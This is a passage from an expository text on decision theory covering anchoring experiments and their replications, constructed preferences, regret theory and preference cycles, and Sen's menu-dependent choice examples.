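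The order matters because recalling some facts makes competing facts harder to recall for a while. Weber and Johnson compare this to almost remembering your new telephone number after a move, then forgetting it when someone reads out the old one. Thinking about the garden can make it harder for the owner to recall the leaking roof, so she and the buyer could know the same things about the house and still value it differently. Psychologists later developed this idea as query theory.

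If memory works this way, asking people about their preferences can also change them. Weber and Johnson cite research in which people who answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a computer bought about a third more computers over the following months. They also cite studies of priming, in which a cue brings related ideas to mind. In one, a supermarket sold more French wine on days it played French music and more German wine on days it played German music. The priming evidence is less secure, because researchers have since failed to reproduce some famous results, including one Weber and Johnson cite, in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age.

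### Coherent arbitrariness

If people work out what something is worth to them only when asked, an irrelevant number, which psychologists call an anchor, might change their answer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it.

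The students had a reason to answer honestly, because each of them might really buy one of the products. If the second answer counted, the experimenters drew a price at random, and the student bought the product at that price only if it was no higher than the maximum they had stated. Overstating the maximum risked paying too much, and understating it risked missing a good price. Even so, students with higher numbers offered much more:

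| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Design book | Chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 | $12.82 | $9.55 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 | $16.18 | $10.64 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 | $15.82 | $12.45 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 | $19.27 | $13.27 |
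| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 | $30.00 | $20.64 |

The highest fifth offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the students' prices were sensible relative to one another but started from an arbitrary point.

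To rule out the possibility that the students were merely unsure how much they would enjoy the products, Ariely and colleagues used an experience people could sample in advance, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. After hearing it for 30 seconds, some of the 132 participants said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others said whether they would for 50 cents, and a third group was not asked. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40 and the third group for 44. Nine rounds of pricing did not bring the groups closer together, but all of them asked for more when the sound was longer.

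Another 90 students took their anchors from their social security numbers and priced sounds ten times as long. Students with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average and the rest for $3.55. The order of the sounds mattered too. Students who priced the 600-second sound first asked for $5.16, while those who priced it last, after two shorter ones, asked for $7.15. For the 100-second sound, the prices were $3.78 when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. The students seem to have had only a vague idea of what their first price should be, whatever the length of the sound, and then moved sensibly up or down from it.

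The effect persisted when students competed in an auction. In groups of six to eight, they bid the payment they would accept for listening to the sound. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid. The average payment was 8 cents after a 10-cent anchor and 59 cents after a $1 anchor. Bids within each group converged over time, but each group converged on its own arbitrary level.

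Ariely and colleagues also tested whether people keep following the last number they saw. They played 44 students three different sounds, with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers. Students who started at 90 cents had just seen the 10-cent anchor, but they still asked for 63 cents, compared with 45 cents for those who started at 10 and had just seen 90. If the students had taken the anchors as information about the sounds, the order shouldn't have mattered so much.

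In a final experiment without money, participants compared listening to the sound with drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. On average, those first asked about one minute of the sound would put up with 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. Both groups accepted longer sounds to avoid larger drinks.

Ariely and colleagues explain how orderly answers could arise without stable preferences. Suppose a woman would find any price from $5 to $30 acceptable for an average bottle of wine, and any price from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Asked if she would pay $25 for the average bottle, she says yes for no strong reason. She then decides that the rare bottle must be worth more than $25, and her later prices respect that ranking. If she remembered all her choices and accepted transitivity, she would never violate it. An economist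 who saw only those choices could describe them with a utility function, although a different first question would have led to a different function. Consistent choices are therefore not enough to show that someone had preferences before being asked.

### How much of the effect survives

The first experiments on anchors and prices had few participants and large effects, so other researchers tried to reproduce them. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Participants who had seen the 50-cent anchor asked for about 25 cents on average, and those who had seen the 10-cent anchor asked for about 20. The 29% difference was a little over half the 50% in the original, and it was not statistically significant. It disappeared when the researchers removed the cap of just over one euro that they had placed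 on the highest answers to match the original analysis.

Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson objected on their blog Data Colada (*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, 2013) that this result was too imprecise to count as a failure to replicate. It was compatible with both no effect and a percentage effect much larger than the original. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to push them down. The Bologna students also responded less to the length of the sound. In both experiments, the anchor's effect was roughly a third as large as the effect of lengthening the sound from 10 seconds to 60. Maniadis and colleagues themselves warned against concluding much from one small experiment.

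Later work suggests the source of the anchor matters. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, asked 316 participants in Amsterdam to roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Each person said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then gave the lowest price they would accept. That lowest price averaged €6.07 for the half with higher rolls and €5.79 for the other half. The difference was not significant, and the sample was large enough to detect a much smaller effect than Ariely and colleagues had reported.

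Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis had found similar results in 2012 with ordinary goods and lotteries. The high-anchor groups in the 2012 study valued the items at 96% to 100% of what the low-anchor groups did, according to Ioannidis and colleagues' figures. When Ioannidis and colleagues pooled experiments with real payments, they found no effect of plainly random anchors, though only these two papers had used such anchors. They found a sizable effect where people could have taken the anchor as a clue to the item's value. They count social security numbers among the possible clues because about a third of the participants in a 1999 experiment said they had thought the number was informative.

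A larger review, *Anchoring in Economics* by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, reaches a less stark conclusion. It combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found an average correlation of about 0.27 between the anchor and the stated value. The correlation was 0.42 when the anchor had some relevance to the item and 0.21 when it was random. The figure for random anchors includes experiments with social security numbers, which may be why it is above zero. Studies in which every participant made a decision with real money averaged 0.16, but incentives made no clear difference once Li and colleagues accounted for other differences between the studies.

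A correlation of 0.21 means the anchor accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's prices. In the original experiment with six products, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, or 10% to 27% of the variation. So random anchors seem to change valuations, but much less than that experiment suggested, and perhaps not at all when people watch the number come from a die.

Anchoring has a larger effect on judgments in general, including estimates of fact such as the number of African countries in the United Nations, than on valuations. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, collected 2,601 results and found that high and low anchors moved answers apart by 0.83 standard deviations on average. They describe the effect as still large after correcting for extensive publication bias. The comparable figure for the valuations reviewed by Li and colleagues would be roughly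 0.55. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports weaker or absent effects when the anchor is a random number and when people know the subject. Anchoring alone can't show that no answer existed before the question, since an anchor can also change an estimate of a fact that was already settled.

Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that anchoring of valuations is mainly a matter of gullibility, because people mistake a useless number for a useful one. That may be right, but it doesn't show that people have a fixed price in mind. It can be sensible to take a high price for an unknown wine as a sign of quality, but the people who priced the scream had already heard it, and no outside number could tell them how much they disliked it. If they still took 50 cents as a hint, they probably had no firm price of their own.

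### A strong claim and a moderate one

Taken literally, the last umpire's remark means that people have no preferences until someone asks. Slovic makes a weaker claim, applying the idea of construction to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and the state of the environment. On this moderate view, people already have preferences among familiar things and build new ones when they face something unfamiliar. Weber and Johnson think that people neither build preferences from nothing each time nor keep them entirely fixed, because what they retrieve from memory depends partly on past experience.

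The evidence favours the moderate claim. The business students' prices varied with their social security numbers, but almost all of them preferred the better wine, and it is hard to believe they made up this preference during the experiment. In the experiment with the longer sounds, students also ranked the scream against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding the milk had gone bad. Their anchors strongly affected their prices but had no detectable effect on this ranking. When Ioannidis and colleagues looked at anchors that people might have found informative, they saw larger effects on unfamiliar goods than on familiar ones.

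People can be unsure how much even familiar goods are worth to them. Ariely and colleagues describe a study by Frederick and Fischhoff in which people priced small and large quantities of goods such as toilet paper and tuna. When the same people priced both quantities, the gap between the two prices was 2.5 times as large as when different people priced each one. Shoppers know they prefer more toilet paper to less, but apparently not exactly how much more they would pay for it. This uncertainty can be extreme with unfamiliar goods. In a study by Kahneman and Knetsch, people offered about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as others offered to clean all of them.

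People most often seem to lack a rate of exchange between unlike things, such as lives and public money, or an unpleasant noise and cash. They can rank options without such a rate when one option is better in every respect, or when they have compared the options many times before. Neither of the two bets is better in every respect, because the safe bet offers a better chance of winning and the long shot offers a bigger prize. The psychologist David Krantz suggested in 1991 that in such cases there may be nothing to maximise, because people have many goals that they cannot measure on a common scale. Their preferences would then be incomplete before the question was asked, and different methods of asking would complete them differently.

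The same kind of inconsistency can therefore be a mistake in some cases but not in others. A man who always prefers tea to coffee but orders coffee by accident has made a mistake, because his order contradicts a preference he already has. Someone who has never had to compare cleaner air with a computer has no earlier preference for her answers to contradict. Her answers may still be poor if she overlooked something that matters to her or simply echoed the wording of the question.

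Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic applied this view in 1993 to surveys that ask the public to put a price on nature. They argued that researchers should help people break the decision into parts and weigh each part before answering, and should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects." The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a danger in the same idea for doctors who leave the choice of treatment to their patients. If a patient forms her preference during the conversation, the doctor helps to form it and must avoid imposing his own.

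## Regret theory and the case for rational cycles

Mispricing explains most preference reversals, but about one in ten of those that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman analysed in 1990 involved a preference cycle. Regret theory could explain such cycles. It assumes that when people choose between two gambles, they consider how they would feel if the one they turned down paid more. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, who published the theory in 1982, argued that someone who chooses this way can have cyclical preferences and still be rational.

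David Bell and Peter Fishburn independently published closely related theories in the same year. Most other theories that try to explain departures from expected utility, including prospect theory, keep transitivity and give up independence. Regret theory gives up transitivity instead, and Bleichrodt and Wakker (2015) call it a bold alternative to the alternatives.

### How regret enters a choice

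The theory describes a gamble by what it pays in each state, meaning each way that things could turn out. Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and a woman can choose between two of these options:

| Ticket drawn | Long shot | Safer bet | Sure £4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | £18 | £8 | £4 |
| 31–60 | £0 | £8 | £4 |
| 61–100 | £0 | £0 | £4 |

She first values each payoff as if she had simply received it, without having chosen it over anything else. This value is C, her utility without regret. She then compares the two options ticket by ticket. If her option pays more than the other, she will be glad of her choice as well as of the money, and if it pays less, she will regret it. A function Q turns each gap in C into the weight it carries in her decision. She weakly prefers option A1 to option A2 when

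Σ p × Q[C(A1) − C(A2)] ≥ 0

where p is the chance of each state and the sum runs over all the states. Q increases with the size of the gap. It is also an odd function, so falling behind by a certain amount counts against an option exactly as much as being ahead by that amount counts in its favour.

If Q left every gap unchanged, regret theory would be the same as expected utility theory. Its predictions differ when Q is convex for gains, so that a gap twice as large counts more than twice as much. Economists call a person with such a Q regret-averse.

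States in which both options pay the same drop out of the sum, so regret theory satisfies the sure-thing principle. It therefore cannot explain Savage's original answers if a single ticket draw decides all four gambles, as in the table of his choices. It can explain them if each gamble has its own draw, because the two options in a choice can then draw different tickets and their shared prizes no longer cancel.

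### A cycle worked through

To see how a cycle can arise, let C(x) = x^0.8 and, for gains, Q(x) = x^1.5. The utilities of £18, £8, £4 and £0 are then 10.10, 5.28, 3.03 and 0.

Suppose the woman compares the safer bet with the long shot. On tickets 1–30, the long shot is ahead by 4.82, which Q turns into 10.58. On tickets 31–60, the safer bet is ahead by 5.28, which becomes 12.13. Each set of tickets has a 30% chance, so the safer bet wins by 3.64 to 3.17. The same calculation gives the other two comparisons:

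| Preferred option | Rejected option | Weight for preferred | Weight for rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | Long shot | 3.64 | 3.17 |
| Long shot | Sure £4 | 5.64 | 3.69 |
| Sure £4 | Safer bet | 2.11 | 2.02 |

Her preferences form a cycle. Without regret, the safer bet would be worth 3.17 to her and each of the other options about 3.03, so she would rank the safer bet first.

The cycle arises because one large gap counts for more than the same gap split in two. On tickets 1–30, the gap between £18 and £4 counts for 18.8, but the gap between £18 and £8 counts for only 10.6 and the gap between £8 and £4 for 3.4. In expected utility theory the parts add up to the whole, so the margins of preference around any circle of options add up to zero and cannot all be positive. For this woman they add up to 2.49 in the direction of her cycle and to −2.49 in the other. Regret aversion can therefore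 produce a cycle in one direction but not in the opposite one. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) prove this for all sets of options with this structure in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*.

Her cycle would also lead to the usual preference reversal. She prefers the long shot to £4, so she should price it above £4. She prefers £4 to the safer bet, so she should price the safer bet below £4, even though she would choose it over the long shot. For bets arranged like these, the theory rules out the opposite reversal, which experimenters do find much less often.

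Regret theory also implies that the choice can depend on which tickets win. Suppose the long shot pays its £18 on tickets 71–100 instead of 1–30. Each bet's prize and chance of winning stay the same, but the two bets now never win together. The weights become 9.63 for the long shot and 7.28 for the safer bet, so the woman switches to the long shot. Expected utility theory and prospect theory both predict that she will not switch.

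### Whether it is rational to avoid regret

Loomes and Sugden defended these preferences by arguing that regret is a real consequence of choosing. If the woman takes the £4 and then draws ticket 12, she has £4 and knows she could have had £18. If she knows this will bother her, it would be irrational to ignore it when she chooses.

They also denied that a money pump would work on her. Each of her preferences applies when only two options are available. Once she sees that she could have any of the three, her regret at ending up with one depends on both of the others, and her pairwise preferences no longer determine what she will do. Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, likewise notes the argument that she would recognise and avoid an attempt to exploit her.

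This reply works only if she knows about all the trades. A trader who conceals the later offers could still take her money, though Gustafsson does not count losing to a better-informed trader as irrational. The reply also assumes that holding a bet after passing up another differs from just holding it, but Gustafsson would treat the missed chance as a sunk cost.

Bleichrodt and Wakker object to the regret itself. Regret can be useful when someone learns from it to read a contract before signing. But the woman could not have known which ticket she would draw, and she learns nothing from drawing ticket 12 about how to choose next time, so regretting her choice only harms her. With the numbers used above, the prospect of regret leads her to take £4 over the safer bet, which she would value more highly if she could stop making the comparison.

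This objection is persuasive as a criticism of the regret, but less so as a criticism of the choice. People cannot always get rid of feelings that do them no good. Someone who knows that flying is safe may still be sensible to take the train if she would spend the week before the flight afraid. If the woman could learn not to mind what the other bet would have paid, she should, and her cycle would disappear. Until then, she has a reason to take her regret into account.

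Her reason is weaker if she will never find out what the other option would have paid. Someone who turns down a job, for example, seldom learns how it would have gone. Yet the formula gives regret the same weight whether or not she learns the result of the ticket she rejected.

### Three options at once

The formula compares two options, so it doesn't determine what the woman should choose when all three are available. Her pairwise preferences don't settle it either, because for each option, she prefers another. The theory needs an account of which missed payoff she will regret.

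She could compare each option with both of the others and add up the margins. The long shot then scores 1.48, the safer bet 0.37 and the sure £4 −1.85, so she takes the long shot. Or she might compare each payoff only with the best one available on that ticket and choose the option with the least expected regret. Her expected regret would be 5.29 for the safer bet, 5.75 for the long shot and 6.65 for the £4, so she takes the safer bet. With only two options, both rules always agree with the original formula, so experiments on pairs cannot show which rule is right.

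Any such extension also conflicts with contraction consistency. If she takes the long shot from all three, she will switch to the safer bet when someone withdraws the £4. If she takes the safer bet, she will switch to the £4 when someone withdraws the long shot. A defender of regret theory therefore has to give up contraction consistency as well as transitivity.

### Cycles without prices

Loomes and Sugden claimed that a person who expects to feel regret may reasonably have cyclical preferences. This claim is normative, so it could be true even if nobody had such preferences. Whether people do choose this way is a descriptive question. Finding cycles in an experiment would not show that the cycles are rational, because people might produce them by mistake or by following the page layout.

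Preference reversals are poor evidence for the descriptive claim. Mispricing could produce them, and the economists Charles Holt, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra argued in the 1980s that the usual ways of paying participants could too, even in people whose preferences were transitive. Loomes and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which nobody named a price. They gave 200 people 20 choices each between pairs of gambles. Fifteen of the choices were between options from the same set of three, with five sets in all, and half of the participants saw the set that includes the £18 long shot.

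Each participant picked a sealed envelope containing a numbered ticket, and after they had answered every question, a die roll decided which choice would count. Participants could read all the questions before answering and go back to change their answers. Holt had suggested that people might treat a whole experiment as a single lottery. But someone who did that would have no reason to favour one direction of cycle over the other, because both would give the same chance of playing each of the three options.

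The participants cycled more often in the direction that regret theory predicts. In the set with the £18 long shot, 16 out of 100 people showed the predicted cycle and 2 showed the opposite one. The predicted cycle was more common in all ten sets that the two groups saw, and in seven of them the difference was statistically significant. Of the 200 participants, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the other and 11 in both. The remaining 72 never cycled.

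How often slips produce each cycle depends on how people rank the options to begin with, so Loomes and colleagues were not quite right to reason that slips should produce the two cycles equally often. In the set with the £18 long shot, 42 people ranked the £4 first, the safer bet second and the long shot last. Anyone with this ranking who slips when choosing between the long shot and the £4 will show the predicted cycle. A slip on the same choice produces the opposite cycle in someone with the opposite ranking, but only six people had that ranking.

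Judging by the answers across all ten sets, slips would make the predicted cycle roughly two and a half times as common as the opposite one if they were equally likely on every question. It was nearly five times as common, at 169 cases to 35. Slips could explain more of the difference if some questions were harder than others. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti made a similar argument in 1993, that random error might account for the cycles.

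### Split columns

The layout of the questions may also explain the cycles. Starmer and Sugden reported in 1993 that people give an outcome more weight when it is shown as two separate events than when it is shown as one event with the same total chance. In the 1991 experiment, the choice between the safer bet and the long shot had separate columns for tickets 1–30 and 31–60, so the £8 prize appeared twice. In the choice between the safer bet and the £4, it appeared once, in a single column for tickets 1–60. If seeing £8 twice makes the safer bet more attractive, people may prefer it to the long shot but prefer the £4 to it, which pushes them towards the predicted cycle.

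Starmer and Sugden later repeated the test with a layout that divided the columns the same way in every question. With prizes of £18, £8 and £4, 12.2% of participants showed the predicted cycle and 2.2% the opposite one under the original layout, compared with 11.1% and 3.3% under the new layout, so the split columns seemed to make little difference. But the predicted cycles were less common when each option appeared in its own strip, without the shared columns that help people compare payoffs ticket by ticket. Starmer and Sugden concluded that regret caused the cycles but its influence depended on the display.

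Humphrey was not convinced, because different people had seen the two column layouts and the groups chose differently even on a question that was identical in both. He inferred that the group with the new layout disliked risk more, which could have hidden an effect of the split columns. He then ran his own experiment, showing every choice in strips and varying how often each payoff appeared. He found some evidence that splitting mattered, but also a significant number of cycles that splitting could not explain. He thought that regret combined with an effect of the display fitted the results best.

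The effect of the display makes it harder to claim that these cycles are rational. Moving a line on the page doesn't change what either option pays on any ticket, so the woman has no more to regret in one layout than in the other. She could defend a cycle that comes from regret by pointing to how she will feel, but if the cycle depends on the layout, her choices also violate description invariance. She might reply that a clearer table reminds her of regret she would feel anyway, but then her choices from the less clear display would be the mistaken ones.

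### Similarity and cycles the other way

Brett Day and Loomes reported in 2010 that the same group of people produced cycles mainly in the direction regret theory predicts for some sets of gambles and mainly in the opposite direction for others, which regret aversion alone cannot explain.

Some theorists think people compare options along one dimension at a time and ignore small differences. Amos Tversky used this idea in 1969 to design five gambles, with 7 to 11 chances in 24 of winning. The gamble with 7 chances paid $5.00, and each extra chance reduced the prize by 25 cents, so the gamble with 11 chances paid $4.00. A person comparing two neighbouring gambles may hardly notice the difference in chances and choose the larger prize. She would then prefer each gamble to the one with the next smaller prize. But when she compares the first with the last, the difference between 7 and 11 chances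 is obvious, and she may choose the $4.00 gamble, which completes a cycle. Tversky found such cycles in a minority of participants.

Loomes and Sugden's defence does not cover these cycles. The woman who avoids regret is responding to something she expects to feel, but a person who ignores a small difference in chances overlooks something that affects how often she wins. Ignoring it may save her effort, but four differences that are each too small to notice add up to one she cares about.

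Loomes proposed a more flexible model, the perceived relative argument model, in 2010. In it, people give a difference more or less weight depending on how it compares with the other differences, rather than simply noticing or ignoring it. They can do this with both chances and payoffs, while in regret theory the chances are not adjusted.

Researchers still disagree about how many of the cycles in older experiments were real. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that the rate of violations of transitivity in studies such as Tversky's was within statistical error. Jay Myung and colleagues had reanalyzed Tversky's data in 2005 and concluded that the violations were genuine, though they compared only a limited set of models. *Identifying nontransitive preferences*, by Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, also addresses the problem of telling cyclical preferences from noisy choices.

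### A test fitted to each person

A regret-averse person will cycle only if the payoffs fall in a certain range, which depends on her own C and Q. Most experiments give everyone the same gambles, so the payoffs may fall outside that range for many participants. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) first measured each person's C and Q and then designed gambles that should make that person cycle.

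The participants were 54 students in Rotterdam, though the researchers later excluded four whose answers suggested confusion. The researchers first looked for payoffs equally spaced in utility for each student. One gamble gave a 1/3 chance of €20 and a 2/3 chance of €16. In the other, the €16 fell to €11, and the researchers used a series of choices to find how far the €20 had to rise to make up for this. They then replaced the €20 with the amount each student required and repeated the procedure until they had a ladder of six payoffs. Each step made up for the same €5 reduction, so according to regret theory each step was worth the same to the student. The average ladder was €20, €33, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60 and €90.40.

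Another set of choices measured regret aversion. Of the 50 students, 35 gave extra weight to large gaps. On average, a gap of just under two steps counted about three times as much as a gap of one step.

The researchers used each student's ladder to build 14 sets of three gambles. For a student with the average ladder, one of the sets would have been:

| Chance | Gamble A | Gamble B | Gamble C |
|---|---|---|---|
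| 1/3 | €75.60 | €45.50 | €60.90 |
| 1/3 | €75.60 | €90.40 | €60.90 |
| 1/3 | €45.50 | €60.90 | €75.60 |

Gamble A is two steps ahead of B in the first row and one step behind in each of the others. B leads C by two steps in the second row and trails by one in each of the others, and C leads A by two steps in the third row and trails by one in each of the others. If Q left the gaps unchanged, the student would be indifferent among all three gambles. But if a two-step gap counts for more than two single steps, she must prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Loomes's 2010 model predicts the same cycle for anyone who gives extra weight to the larger advantage.

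The students rarely cycled. The share ranged from 6% to 20% across the 14 sets and averaged about 10%. Tossing a coin for every choice would have produced cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The cycles also did not favour the predicted direction. On average, 4% of students in each set showed the predicted cycle and about 6% showed the opposite one.

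Errors don't seem to explain why the predicted cycles were missing. When Baillon and colleagues repeated some of these choices, students gave the same answer 73% of the time, so their answers were fairly noisy. The researchers therefore simulated 120,000 regret-averse people who made errors of various kinds and sizes. In every simulation, more than 25% of the answer patterns were cycles, and in the more realistic simulations around 50% were.

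The results showed some signs of the predicted effect. Among the students who, according to the theories, had the most reason to cycle, those with stronger regret aversion showed slightly more of the predicted cycles, but no one in this group cycled in more than three of the 14 sets. The researchers measured regret using gambles with two possible payoffs but tested for cycles using gambles with three. They acknowledge that people may use simpler rules when choices become more complicated.

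The students did not follow expected utility theory either, and prospect theory predicted their choices better than the theories that allow cycles. The theory assumes that people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, and that they value each gamble separately. A person who chooses this way can break independence but not transitivity. The fit was imperfect, and Baillon and colleagues leave open whether people compare options in some other way. For instance, the options on offer might set the reference point from which a person judges gains and losses.

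## Choices that depend on the menu

People who expect to feel regret may change their choice when an option they had turned down becomes unavailable, which violates contraction consistency. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought that people break this rule for many good reasons, most of them more ordinary than regret. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused."

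Slovic doubted that people's answers always reflect a ranking they already have. The people in Sen's examples know what they want, but an observer who sees only their choices cannot work it out.

In a menu-dependent choice, a person picks x over y but picks y when z is also available. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a man who chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that he could also have crème caramel. He seems irrational, though so far we know only what he chose.

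### Manners, information and rank

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes and analyses Sen's best-known example, in which a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or go without. She goes without because taking the last one would be rude. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. She chooses an apple from the larger menu but refuses it from the smaller one, which violates contraction consistency. The second apple makes it polite to take the first without changing how much she would enjoy it.

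Manners can also produce a preference cycle. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) gives an example from Sen in which a host offers her guest a choice of two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one.

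In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who changes his order when he learns what else is on the menu. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu retell the story in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009). A waiter offers steak or fish, and the diner orders fish. When the waiter returns to say that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, the diner switches to steak. He likes a good steak best, but he doesn't trust a mediocre restaurant to cook one, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

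His taste stays the same throughout. Suppose, for illustration, that a good steak is worth 10 to him, a bad steak 0, and the fish 6 whoever cooks it. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the kitchen is good, ordering steak is worth 5 on average, so he should have the fish. If the frog's legs raise his estimate to 80%, ordering steak is worth 8 on average, so he should switch.

The third chooser always takes the second-largest slice of cake. From a large, a medium and a small slice, he takes the medium one. If someone else takes the large slice first, he takes the small one, even though the medium one is still there. Baccelli (2013) points out in *Le comportement et le concept de choix* that the last apple causes trouble only when a single apple is left, but this man violates contraction consistency again and again as the plate empties. His behaviour is still highly regular, because he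 follows the same rule every time.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate cases in which the menu affects what the chooser believes from cases in which it is part of the standard he applies. The diner wants a well-cooked steak, which he could describe without mentioning any other dish, whereas "the last apple" and "the second-largest slice" are defined by what else is there.

Luce and Raiffa also describe an arbitrator who applies a standard of this kind. He cares how far each party falls short of the most they could have received. In a simple version, he has £100 to divide between two people, either of whom could get all of it. He gives them £50 each, so both fall £50 short. Then he learns that the first person may not receive more than £50. An even split is still possible, but it would now give the first person the most they could get and leave the second £50 short. To make them fall equally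 short, he must give the first £25 and the second £75.

### An objection about the order of events

Baccelli doubts that the cases about information are real violations. He discusses another of Sen's examples, in which someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. If the offer that included cocaine came first, she would not go for tea the next day just because the acquaintance had stopped mentioning cocaine. In the original order, her two choices conflict only because she learned something in between. If she could make both again knowing what she knows now, she would stay at home each time.

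The same goes for the diner while he is in one restaurant. Once he has heard about the frog's legs, he will order steak even if the waiter comes back to say they have run out. But he might eat at two restaurants, one with frog's legs and one without. He can't judge one kitchen by the other's menu, so he can keep ordering steak at the first and fish at the second for years without needing to revise either choice. Baccelli accepts that his objection assumes the various menus all provide clues about a single situation.

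### Describing the options more finely

Someone who wants to keep contraction consistency can answer that steak from a doubtful kitchen and steak from a good kitchen are different options for the diner. Likewise, taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Once the description of each option includes whatever the chooser cares about, nobody in these examples violates the principle.

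Bossert and Suzumura set this out for the invitation to tea. They distinguish four outcomes, which the invited person ranks from best to worst:

1. Tea in a house that she presumes is free of cocaine
2. Staying at home
3. Tea in a house where people take cocaine
4. Taking cocaine

When the acquaintance offers only tea, accepting could lead to the first outcome or the third, and she accepts. When he also offers cocaine, she knows that accepting tea would lead to the third, so she stays at home. Her ranking of the outcomes is transitive and is the same in both cases.

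Baccelli treats the cake in a similar way. The man's choices repeatedly violate the rule if we label the slices by size, but they always satisfy it if we label them by rank, because he takes the second-largest slice from every plate. Baccelli thinks labelling by rank is better because it matches how the man himself sees the plate.

Redescribing the guest's options can make her choices fit the rule, but this does not refute Sen. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that a theorist can redescribe the options only if he knows that she cares about manners and knows what good manners require. He can't learn either from seeing her take an apple on Monday and leave one on Tuesday. He needs to know her aims to decide what she was choosing between, and only then can he test whether her choices obey the rule.

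Baccelli illustrates this by giving each chooser a twin who makes the same choices without the same concerns. The guest's twin doesn't care about manners and just wants fruit. She too takes an apple when there are two and leaves it when there is one, but she has no reason for the difference. The guest is coherent and her twin is not, even though their choices are identical. If that is possible, consistency can't be a property of the choices alone.

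Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that an economist can never be certain that someone's choices are incoherent, because he may always have left some concern out of his description of the options. He can say only that the choices are incoherent if his account of what the person cares about is correct and complete. They just as firmly reject the opposite assumption, that an apparent violation proves there must be a hidden concern.

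### If every difference counts

Redescribing options without limit would have excused Mr. S.'s cycle, and it would also excuse every apparent violation of contraction consistency. A theorist could include the whole menu in the description of each option, so that "an apple from a basket of one" and "an apple from a basket of two" always count as different options. Then no option appears on two menus, and no one can choose it from one and refuse it from another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that this makes violations logically impossible and the rule uninteresting. The claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function relies on the same kind of freedom to redescribe options.

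John Broome illustrated this difficulty in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with an example that Filipović (2024) examines closely in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains unless he was choosing something cultured like Rome instead. If staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home without cowardice, he has four outcomes to rank and his preferences don't form a cycle.

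Filipović contrasts him with Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault, but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. He too can remove the cycle by splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when I could have had Renault" and "Fiat when I could have had Volkswagen". Anyone with cyclic preferences can do this, whatever the options are.

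Broome answered by limiting which differences count. He held that we should treat two outcomes as different if and only if some difference between them could make it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, he said, we may let people describe outcomes as finely as they like but require them to be indifferent between any two that do not differ in a way that matters. Under either version, Maurice may count cowardice if it really makes staying at home worse, but Herb may not count the name of the company he turned down, because it has no effect on his return. Gustafsson relied on a principle of this sort when he dismissed Mr. S.'s missed chance as a sunk cost.

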